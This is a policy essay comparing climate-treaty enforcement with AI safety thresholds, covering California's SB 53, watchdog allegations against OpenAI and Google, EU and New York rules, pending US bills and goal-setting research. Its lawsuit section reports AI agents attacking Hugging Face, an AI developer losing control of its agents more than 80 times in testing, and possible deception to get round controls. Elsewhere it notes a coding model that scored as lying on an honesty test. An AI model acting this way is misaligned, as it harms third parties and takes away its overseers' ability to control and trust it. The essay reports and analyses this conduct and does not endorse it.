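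The penalty also depended on the country having a next allowance, and each country negotiated its own. A government that expected a deduction could ask for a larger allowance to offset it, or refuse any allowance at all. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but took no target for the second period, 2013 to 2020. For the countries that did take targets, the second period came into force only on its last day, 31 December 2020, because it took that long for enough governments to ratify it.

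The enforcement branch had more success with smaller matters. In 2008 it barred Greece from emissions trading for about seven months over faulty emissions accounting, and Greece corrected the problem. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, nine of them by buying credits. Many had easy targets, though, because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed and the 2008 recession had cut emissions elsewhere.

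A fine that a court can collect doesn't have to be deducted from a future allowance, as Kyoto's penalty did. An AI company can drop a voluntary commitment more easily than Canada left Kyoto, but it can't avoid Californian or European law without giving up business there.

The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee, but the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can take up the case of a country that has not filed a pledge, but it can't fine that country.

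### Courts and the 1.5°C limit

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, took a stricter view of the Paris Agreement in a July 2025 opinion, which Vanuatu had led the campaign to request. The court said that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It rejected the argument that a government may put whatever it likes in its pledge.

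The ICJ also found that countries outside the climate treaties have a duty to take proper care not to cause significant harm to the climate. On this view, the United States can't end its obligations by leaving the Paris Agreement. A government that breaches its duties, for example by subsidising fossil fuels, may have to stop and pay compensation. But a country seeking compensation has to show that the breach caused its losses, which is difficult when nearly two hundred governments contributed to the warming.

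The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change is not binding, and the court can decide a dispute between two countries only if both accept its authority. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly backed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among the opponents, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026). Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the United States had pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, and predicts that the vote will have no immediate practical effect. In November, Vanuatu was still arguing that the opinion should guide the COP31 talks, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026). The talks ended without agreement on the main text.

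National courts have made more use of the ICJ opinion. Internazionale reports that a court cited the ICJ when it found that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action* predicts that lawyers will use the resolution as a reference point in future cases.

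National courts can also enforce a numerical threshold. In the Urgenda case, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The country narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. Courts can do this only where the government obeys them, so the ICJ's opinion is least likely to constrain the countries that voted against the resolution. There is also no AI treaty with a shared threshold for the ICJ to interpret.

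### What California's law makes enforceable

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a framework with an unusually clear threshold. The company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. No regulator had to rule on that argument, because California did not yet require companies to follow their frameworks.

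Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, and risks from models the company uses internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments its framework requires.

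The law also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

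Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lists a maximum of $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Employees who report dangers can sue over retaliation but can win only injunctions and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A rival or a member of the public who spots a breach has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

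A $1 million fine is tiny for these companies. The Midas Project's article compares it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. In proportion, someone with $100,000 would pay 14 cents. The law therefore deters companies mainly through publicity and the risk that a court finding will encourage other lawsuits.

The larger weakness is that each company writes the rules it has to follow. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The Midas Project calls this document much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If only the thinner document counts under SB 53, then in February Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing its legal duties.

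A company with a demanding legal framework can still weaken it, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. On a literal reading, a company could change a threshold shortly before releasing a model and explain the change afterwards, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about its compliance in the meantime.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

California's SB 53 had been in effect for about a month when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required against misaligned behaviour, such as a model deceiving its developers. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

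OpenAI said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. It believed this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than that a company follow a plan it chose itself.

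OpenAI may have meant what it said about the framework's intent. But it offered this interpretation in the safety report announcing the model, just as the rule was about to constrain it. A company that finds its own rule unclear could amend it before a release and publish the reason. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler allegation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May to meet its legal duties, sorts models into three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness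 Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach. It could therefore argue that its system cards contain much of the same information under other names. That argument is weakest on loss of control, because even if OpenAI assigned a tier privately, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result by the time of release.

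The penalty clause doesn't define a single violation, so the maximum for three releases with four missing tiers each could be $3 million if a court counted releases or $12 million if it counted missing tiers. As of early December, neither of the Midas Project's allegations appears to have led to a penalty.

The Midas Project is an advocacy group that chooses its cases, but others can check this kind of claim by comparing two public documents. The group has also accused Google of not publishing new risk evaluations for an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, while the model Google had evaluated scored 31.1%. Google first said the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had done additional ones.

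### California's lawsuit

In 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face and later admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

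The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

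The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. These older laws suit the case better in some ways. SB 53 defines most critical incidents by death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the Hugging Face break-in is not known to have caused any of these. The break-in could still count as a critical incident if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe, but that would be hard to prove.

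The older laws also allow stronger remedies. Penalties for unfair competition are at most $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each person misled as a separate violation, so the total can exceed any likely penalty under SB 53. More importantly, a judge can order OpenAI to stop testing models in unsafe conditions, while SB 53's penalty clause mentions only money.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI through his authority over charities. When OpenAI's nonprofit parent restructured the business in October 2025, his office negotiated concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). That authority does not extend to developers without a charity in their structure.

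### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of the large developers have signed a Code of Practice on how to do so. Signatories define risk tiers, decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and send the European Commission their framework and a report on each model. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show the Commission that it complies with the law in another way.

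New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Legislators first approved a version that would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and a higher fine for repeat violations.

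| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who can act | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | Not in SB 53 | Not in the RAISE Act | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

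For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million. Suppose the company would lose $100 million by pausing, and has a 20% chance of being caught and fined the maximum if it doesn't pause. The expected EU fine is $120 million, which is enough to make it pause even if it doesn't care about its reputation. Under SB 53, the expected fine for one violation is $200,000, far less than the company would lose by pausing.

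The Commission may never impose fines close to the maximum, and it has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The EU's rules also apply mainly to models offered in Europe. A developer can release a model elsewhere first and forgo European customers, which is a temporary version of Canada's exit. It can also use a dangerous model internally for months before the Commission receives a report on it.

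### Checking whether a company complied

A fine deters a company only if someone can detect the breach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act before they understand AI, and risk serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it.

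SB 53 provides several ways to check on companies. Companies send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They may remove sensitive details from public documents, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions. Employees can also report problems. But the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing and requires companies only to describe how they use outside testers.

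The Carnegie report recommends that California build up the organisations that can assess models independently and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also discusses how detailed frameworks should be. Detailed frameworks are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company ran a named test by a certain date but can hardly prove that it failed to take "appropriate" care. Some people who worked on the report have since joined organisations it concerns: one author is now at California's emergency office, another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project at OpenAI. The government may struggle to find expert inspectors with no ties to the companies.

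The Midas Project argues that better auditing won't help if the standards are empty, since a company will pass an audit of a framework that it designed to be easy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in their study of 12 frameworks that legislators increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. Their contents therefore matter more than they did when the documents were voluntary. The Midas Project points to financial auditing as an alternative. In the United States, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so companies don't choose the rules for their own accounts.

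Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst and the Carnegie project adviser who moved to OpenAI, defends SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standards. His argument is fair for detailed technical rules, but a law could leave those to experts and still require every framework to contain at least one measurable threshold, a response to crossing it and a deadline for that response. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a middle course in which governments set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

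### Powers to block a model in the pending US bills

No federal law lets the US government stop a company from releasing a model because the model has crossed a safety threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026), compares three proposals that would change this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

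Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

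Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower, requiring the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). When the evidence is uncertain, Schiff's bill would keep the model unreleased until the regulator was satisfied, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the company go ahead unless the government proved its case. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but a government would have had great difficulty proving an imminent catastrophic risk on that evidence.

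Under an approval requirement, a slow or understaffed regulator could hold back useful models for months, and a government could refuse approval to a company it dislikes. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both problems, though not remove them.

The bills may also come late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. At METR's rate, the time horizon of AI models would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Barmann notes that even a bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic has not passed Congress.

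### When governments abandon their own lines

Governments can also undo the thresholds they set. President Trump was able to revoke the federal reporting threshold in a day because a president had created it by executive order. Companies had no reason to object, and nobody else had a clear right to demand its return. California's threshold is safer from a change of leader because legislators would have to vote to repeal it, but the federal government could override it. According to the Midas Project's article, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress pre-empt state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

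Agreements between governments could discourage such reversals, but the existing ones are weak. At Seoul, 27 nations promised to work on shared thresholds, but governments did not agree on one at the later summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The promise had no deadline for adopting a threshold and no penalty for failing to, so it is hard to identify a moment when any government broke it.

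Organisers launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure these were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

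Governments have made some progress on narrower subjects. The EU bans certain uses of AI outright and can fine violators up to 7% of their worldwide revenue, but only for conduct that affects Europe. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest thing to a red line between the two leading AI powers, but neither has offered the other a way to verify it. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments agreed that month to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. They left open whether the rules would be binding.

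The Global Call gave governments about 15 months to reach an agreement with enforcement, which was very ambitious given that they had taken 13 years to get as far as drafting narrower rules on autonomous weapons. The deadline still made the failure easy to see, unlike the Seoul promise. The campaigners could now ask each government which red lines it would accept on its own territory while the others negotiate, much as countries made their own pledges under the Paris Agreement.

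### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also press a company to give up its own red lines. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term, which it refused to do.

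On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove it from its systems within 180 days. The label also bars contractors from using Claude in their Defense Department work, so it goes well beyond a decision to buy from someone else. It may also lead other companies to avoid Anthropic if they want military contracts.

Anthropic used two laws to challenge the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, with opposite results. In summer 2026, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In the other case, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic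 a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

The majority accepted the Pentagon's judgement about a security risk without deciding whether it would be wise to use AI for autonomous warfare or surveillance. Still, the ruling means that a company's red line can count as a reason to exclude its products. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that a military that depends on a supplier's software has to know it will work in a war, and that most people would not want a private company to decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. Anthropic answers that it never agreed to sell its model for these purposes, and that a use can be lawful before legislators have considered what AI makes possible.

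Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions in the same week that it published the version of its policy without the promise to pause. It lost a large customer and took on a legal fight as a result, so companies do sometimes keep restrictions that cost them money. In one respect, the restrictions were easier to keep than the promise to pause, because Anthropic could comply by refusing certain work and did not have to stop developing new models while rivals continued.

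The dispute complicates the case for giving the federal government power over AI thresholds. The Pentagon wants as few limits as possible on its own use of AI, and it answers to the same president as the Commerce Department, where the proposed regulator would set limits for companies. A law could help by applying its red lines to government agencies as well as developers and by letting someone outside the executive branch sue. Anthropic's red lines bind only its own customers, and the Pentagon can still buy from a developer that has none.

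## Whether "every bit counts" sustains effort after a limit is missed

Where nobody can enforce a limit, the people who missed it need another reason to keep trying. Climate scientists and officials have offered one by replacing "stay below 1.5°C" with "every fraction of a degree matters". The new message is accurate for most of the damage from warming. The evidence that it keeps people working is much weaker, and some AI risks don't come in small increments.

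### From a countdown to "every fraction of a degree"

In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without saying how much warming that meant. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace how this vague aim turned into a countdown. Governments first expressed the danger as a temperature. Because warming depends on total carbon dioxide emissions, scientists could then convert the temperature into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. The next step was to estimate how many years were left before the budget ran out.

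In October 2018 the IPCC concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Newspapers took the earliest year and reported that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe. School strikers, Extinction Rebellion and supporters of a Green New Deal in the United States took up the slogan. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, called the deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right". A study announced by the University of Oxford found that the deadline for 1.5°C had already passed unless governments took radical action.

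Asayama and colleagues warned that a climate deadline could backfire as it came closer. Governments could give themselves more time by counting a temporary overshoot as success, or by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to hold the temperature down while emissions continued. Because most climate damage builds up gradually, the deadline could also pass without a visible disaster, and the public might decide that scientists had raised a false alarm. Governments have since adopted the language of overshoot, so the first warning was sound. It is too early to judge the second, since the 2030 deadline is still more than three years away.

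HotWhopper (2019), a blog that defends climate science, replied that scientists should put up with such attacks and that governments would be to blame for a missed deadline. It also argued that near deadlines work better than distant ones.

Scientists used the newer message long before campaigners adopted it, though it is often described as a replacement for the failed one. Hans-Otto Pörtner, who co-chaired one of the IPCC's working groups, said "Every extra bit of warming matters" at the launch of the 2018 report that produced the 12-year slogan. Celeste Saulo, the head of the WMO, said much the same when she announced the temperature for 2024 in January 2025, and added that it held above 1.5°C as well as below. Campaigners did adopt the message as a replacement. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a longtime climate advocate writes that campaigners had built a cliff that the science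 never supported, then hastily switched to "every fraction of a degree matters" when 2024 turned out warmer than 1.5°C.

In 2018, people used "every bit counts" to argue for aiming for 1.5°C instead of 2°C, and by 2025 they were using nearly the same words to argue for carrying on after missing 1.5°C.

### What people do after missing a goal

In 1996, the psychologists Winona Cochran and Abraham Tesser wrote about a "what the hell" effect. Their example was a student who accidentally exceeded a daily calorie limit, then ate apple pie because he or she felt the day was already lost. Janet Polivy and colleagues tested the idea in a 2010 experiment, described in PsyBlog's *The What-The-Hell Effect*. They gave everyone the same slice of pizza but made it look larger to some people. Dieters who thought they had broken their limit then ate over 50% more cookies than people who weren't dieting,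 while dieters who thought they were within it ate no more than anyone else.

Everyone had eaten the same amount of pizza, so the belief that they had failed must have caused the difference. But the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. When Janet Tomiyama and colleagues tracked dieters in everyday life in 2009, they did not find the expected binges.

Soman and Cheema (2004), in *When goals are counterproductive*, argued that people who miss a goal can do worse than people who never had one. In their first experiment, participants imagined having a savings goal and a chance to buy a concert ticket. Those who had already overspent were the most willing to buy it, even compared with those who could still afford it.

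The second experiment involved real work: participants had 30 days to proofread a text, and some also set their own deadline. The group sizes appear in *목표를 안세우는 것이 더 좋다고?* ("Is it better not to set goals?"), a Korean marketing researcher's summary of the paper.

| Group | People | Finished within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Set no deadline | 37 | 62% |
| Met their own deadline | 33 | 100% |
| Missed their own deadline | 38 | 50% |

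People who missed their deadline did somewhat worse than those without one. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to miss a deadline, and those who did may have been busier or less interested from the start. Overall, 73% of those who set a deadline finished, so deadlines seem to have helped on balance. Later deadlines also worked better, the opposite of what HotWhopper claims. Of the people who had to choose a date in the first 15 days, 63% finished, compared with 83% of those who chose a later one.

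To control who failed, Höpfner and Keith (2021), in *Goal Missed, Self Hit*, gave 86 people number puzzles that were either very easy or impossible in the time allowed. Everyone then chose between medium and very hard puzzles for the next round, where each very hard puzzle earned three times the reward of a medium one. Among people who had met the first goal, 63% chose the very hard puzzles, compared with 11% of those who had failed.

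That difference probably doesn't reflect a huge loss of motivation. The people who failed had just learned that the very hard puzzles were impossible, while the others had seen only easy ones, so choosing the medium puzzles was sensible. Höpfner and Keith's other experiment is more informative. They gave 185 people an intelligence test and told some of them, regardless of their answers, that they had met or missed the goal. The two groups' reported motivation differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Healy, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting subsequent task performance from goal motivation and goal failure*, studied 134 athletes who tried to cycle a set distance in eight minutes. Missing that goal did not appear to harm their performance on a mental task afterwards.

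### Goals with a costly reserve

Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu tried to prevent discouragement by building some slack into the goal. *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves in Goal Preference and Persistence* (Sharif, 2017) reports an experiment in which 226 people could do a tedious typing task every day for a week. They earned a dollar a day, plus a five-dollar bonus if they met their goal. One group had a goal of five days and another had a goal of seven. A third also had a seven-day goal, but with two excused absences "in case you need it".

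The five-day group and the group with the reserve had to do the same amount of work to earn the bonus. But 52.5% of people with the reserve earned it, compared with 25.9% of the five-day group and 21.1% of those with a strict seven-day goal. Sharif suggests that people don't like to use up an emergency allowance, so they aim for the harder target and still have some protection if they miss. In a separate experiment with 601 people, those with an "emergency" point tried slightly harder than those with an otherwise identical "bonus" point, though the difference could have been due to chance.

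Sharif and Shu (2019), in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, gave 273 students and staff at an American university a daily step goal 20% above their usual level and followed them for four weeks. On the day after a miss, people with two emergency skips a week reached their goal 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people who had to reach it five days a week and 37% for people who had to reach it every day. The skips helped only people who used them after a miss.

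These results are encouraging for anyone who has missed a target, but they don't directly support "every bit counts". A reserve keeps the strict goal and adds a small, fixed number of exceptions agreed in advance. "Every bit counts" sets no fixed goal, so it is more like telling someone to do their best. Höpfner and Keith point out that over 1,000 studies have found that difficult, specific goals improve performance more than vague or easy ones. So the message may make failure less discouraging, but at the loss of much of the benefit of having a goal.

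Strict goals also have a drawback. *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) found that people who had missed a goal were more likely to behave unethically than people who were trying to do their best. The effect was strongest among people who had only narrowly missed. This is relevant to AI companies, which often run their own tests and choose their own pass marks.

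### Reactions to losing 1.5°C

Few experiments directly compare "we have lost 1.5°C" with "every fraction matters", so the best evidence comes from studies of climate messages in general. Probably the largest is a 2024 study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, which tested 11 messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Alarming information made people about 12% more willing to share a climate message on social media. But none of the 11 increased the work people did on a tedious online task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. Stated concern therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a message sustains effort.

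The economist Stefanie Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them short videos. Videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for those policies, while videos that only described the effects of climate change did not. "Every fraction of a degree matters" is a statement about effects, so it may do little to increase support unless it comes with a policy that people expect to work.

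Many people may never have cared about the 1.5°C limit. John Marshall, who runs a nonprofit that tests climate messages, told Fast Company Middle East that 1.5°C is useful as a goal for leaders but that talking about it holds the climate movement back. If the public never cared much about the limit, missing it should discourage ordinary people less than campaigners fear.

People who follow the subject closely have more reason to despair. In 2024 the *Guardian* surveyed 380 senior IPCC authors and found that only 6% expected the world to stay within 1.5°C. Many felt hopeless or angry, but many also said the work had to continue because each fraction of a degree avoided would reduce suffering. They chose this career and chose to answer the survey, so they may be unusually persistent. *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, a study based on conversations with people in Poland, found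 that participants needed hope to stay engaged but distrusted naive optimism about technology. Protesters inspired them and climate summits disheartened them, which suggests that "every bit counts" may be less convincing from the officials who missed the limit.

### Governments and companies after a missed target

After a government misses a target, its next step depends more on voters, costs and the law than on the kind of discouragement a dieter feels. Germany had promised to cut its emissions by 40% from their 1990 level by 2020, but in early 2018 its incoming coalition conceded that it would probably miss the target. The government then increased its efforts, passing a law in 2019 that set annual limits for each part of the economy. Germany met its 2020 target after all, partly because of the pandemic. But the transport sector repeatedly exceeded its limits, and in 2024 parliament changed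 the law so that a single sector's excess no longer required the responsible ministry to produce an emergency plan.

The German case suggests that missing a target can lead a government either to try harder or to weaken the rule. Germany tried harder when it faced school strikes and European obligations, and weakened the rule when complying would have required unpopular measures for drivers. The wording of the goal probably had little to do with either decision.

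With companies, the greater danger is that nobody notices a missed target. A 2025 study by Xiaoyan Jiang and colleagues examined 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. About 9% missed them, and another 31% stopped mentioning them. The press reported only a handful of the failures, and investors hardly reacted, although the companies had received favourable coverage when they announced the targets. "Every bit counts" would make this worse, because a company could present almost any reduction as a success.

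### Where the message is accurate

Since each tenth of a degree does damage, further emissions cuts are still useful after a limit is missed. Many economists also assume that damage grows faster than temperature. In a simple model where damage rises with the square of warming, going from 1.5°C to 1.6°C adds 1.6² − 1.5² = 0.31 units of damage, while going from 2.5°C to 2.6°C adds 0.51. Under that assumption, preventing a tenth of a degree of warming avoids more damage after a limit is missed than before.

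"Every bit counts" is less accurate near a tipping point, where a little extra warming can set off a large change that continues by itself. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland ice sheet's tipping point lies between 0.8°C and 3°C of warming. If it lies above 1.5°C, and every temperature from there to 3°C is equally likely to be the tipping point, warming from 1.5°C to 1.6°C has a one-in-15 chance of starting an irreversible collapse.

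Each tenth of a degree still counts on average, but the ice sheet would either not collapse or collapse on a very large scale. Once a collapse had begun, further emissions cuts could slow the melting but not save the ice sheet. A large group of scientists concluded in October 2025 that warm-water coral reefs had already passed their tipping point. Every fraction of a degree still matters for the world as a whole, but that is little comfort to people who make their living from a reef.

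### Small and large risks from AI

*Notes from the other existential risk* compares climate and AI campaigning. It argues that debates over when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) will arrive and how to define it also rest on an imaginary cliff, because there may be no exact moment when the technology becomes dangerous. The essay therefore recommends preparations that would help under any forecast, and warns against treating them as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", and climate adaptation was underfunded for decades.

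According to the essay, organised pressure is more likely than wording to sustain effort. Shock soon fades after many floods and heatwaves, and it faded after the Hugging Face break-in because AI safety had no broad movement to hold people's attention. The essay suggests that campaigners could build one around people's existing worries. In an Anthropic survey, 64% of people were concerned about losing jobs to AI and only 27% about AI escaping human control.

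The essay acknowledges that the comparison with climate change is imperfect. Another difference is that AI's harm may be more concentrated. One AI model might carry more risk than all the others together, whereas no single power station could cause half of the world's climate damage. A simple calculation shows how much this matters, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

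Suppose companies release ten powerful models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If better safeguards halve the risk of every release, this chance falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%. Suppose instead that one of the ten has a 50% chance of causing an irrecoverable loss, such as human extinction.

| Risk of the ten releases | Total risk | Total after halving the 1% risks |
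|---|---|---|
| 1% each | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 1% for nine, 50% for one | 54.3% | 52.2% |

In the first case, effort reduces risk even if it starts late, so giving up because someone has already crossed a line would be a mistake. If companies ignored a threshold for five releases and then halved the risk of the remaining five, the total risk would be 7.3%, and they would get about half the benefit of having started at the beginning.

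In the second case, improving the nine lower-risk models achieves very little. Halving the one large risk would reduce the total risk to 31.5%, and cancelling that release would reduce it to 8.6%. "Every bit counts" is still true, but it leaves out that one decision matters far more than the other nine.

If the dangerous release goes ahead and nothing bad happens, the nine other models still have a combined risk of 8.6%, and halving each one's risk would cut this to 4.4%. Further effort is therefore worthwhile after a lucky escape, but it would achieve nothing after an irrecoverable loss, whatever message people are given.

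### Keeping a point at which someone must stop

One objection to incremental language is that it removes the point at which anyone has to stop. A company that cut a model's risk from 50% to 25% could truthfully claim an enormous improvement and then release the model. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with regular reports and nonbinding goals, which have this weakness because the company could make progress on its goals every year without ever having to hold a model back.

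Companies can also use the same reasoning to justify risks, which is how marginal-risk clauses allow risk creep. In the first example, each of the ten releases adds only about one percentage point to the total risk, so someone who would reject a 9.6% chance of catastrophe might approve all ten one at a time.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on incremental language alone, but companies and governments can use it alongside fixed limits. Radiation safety has combined the two approaches for decades. Regulators assume that every extra dose slightly raises the risk of cancer, so employers have to keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Many countries also limit a worker's dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years. As with 1.5°C, nothing special happens at exactly that dose, but employers use the limit to decide when to keep someone away from further exposure. They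 must still protect everyone else after one worker reaches it.

In the second AI example, a rule that stopped the most dangerous release would reduce the total risk from 54.3% to 8.6%. Also halving the risk of each of the other nine would reduce it to 4.4%. These reductions assume that testers can recognise the dangerous model before its release, which they may not be able to do. If they had only an even chance of recognising it, the combined approach would leave an average risk of about 28%. That is still terrible, but much lower than the 52.2% that would remain if companies halved the risk of the nine safer models and had no rule for stopping the tenth.

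## How to write a threshold that still works after it is crossed

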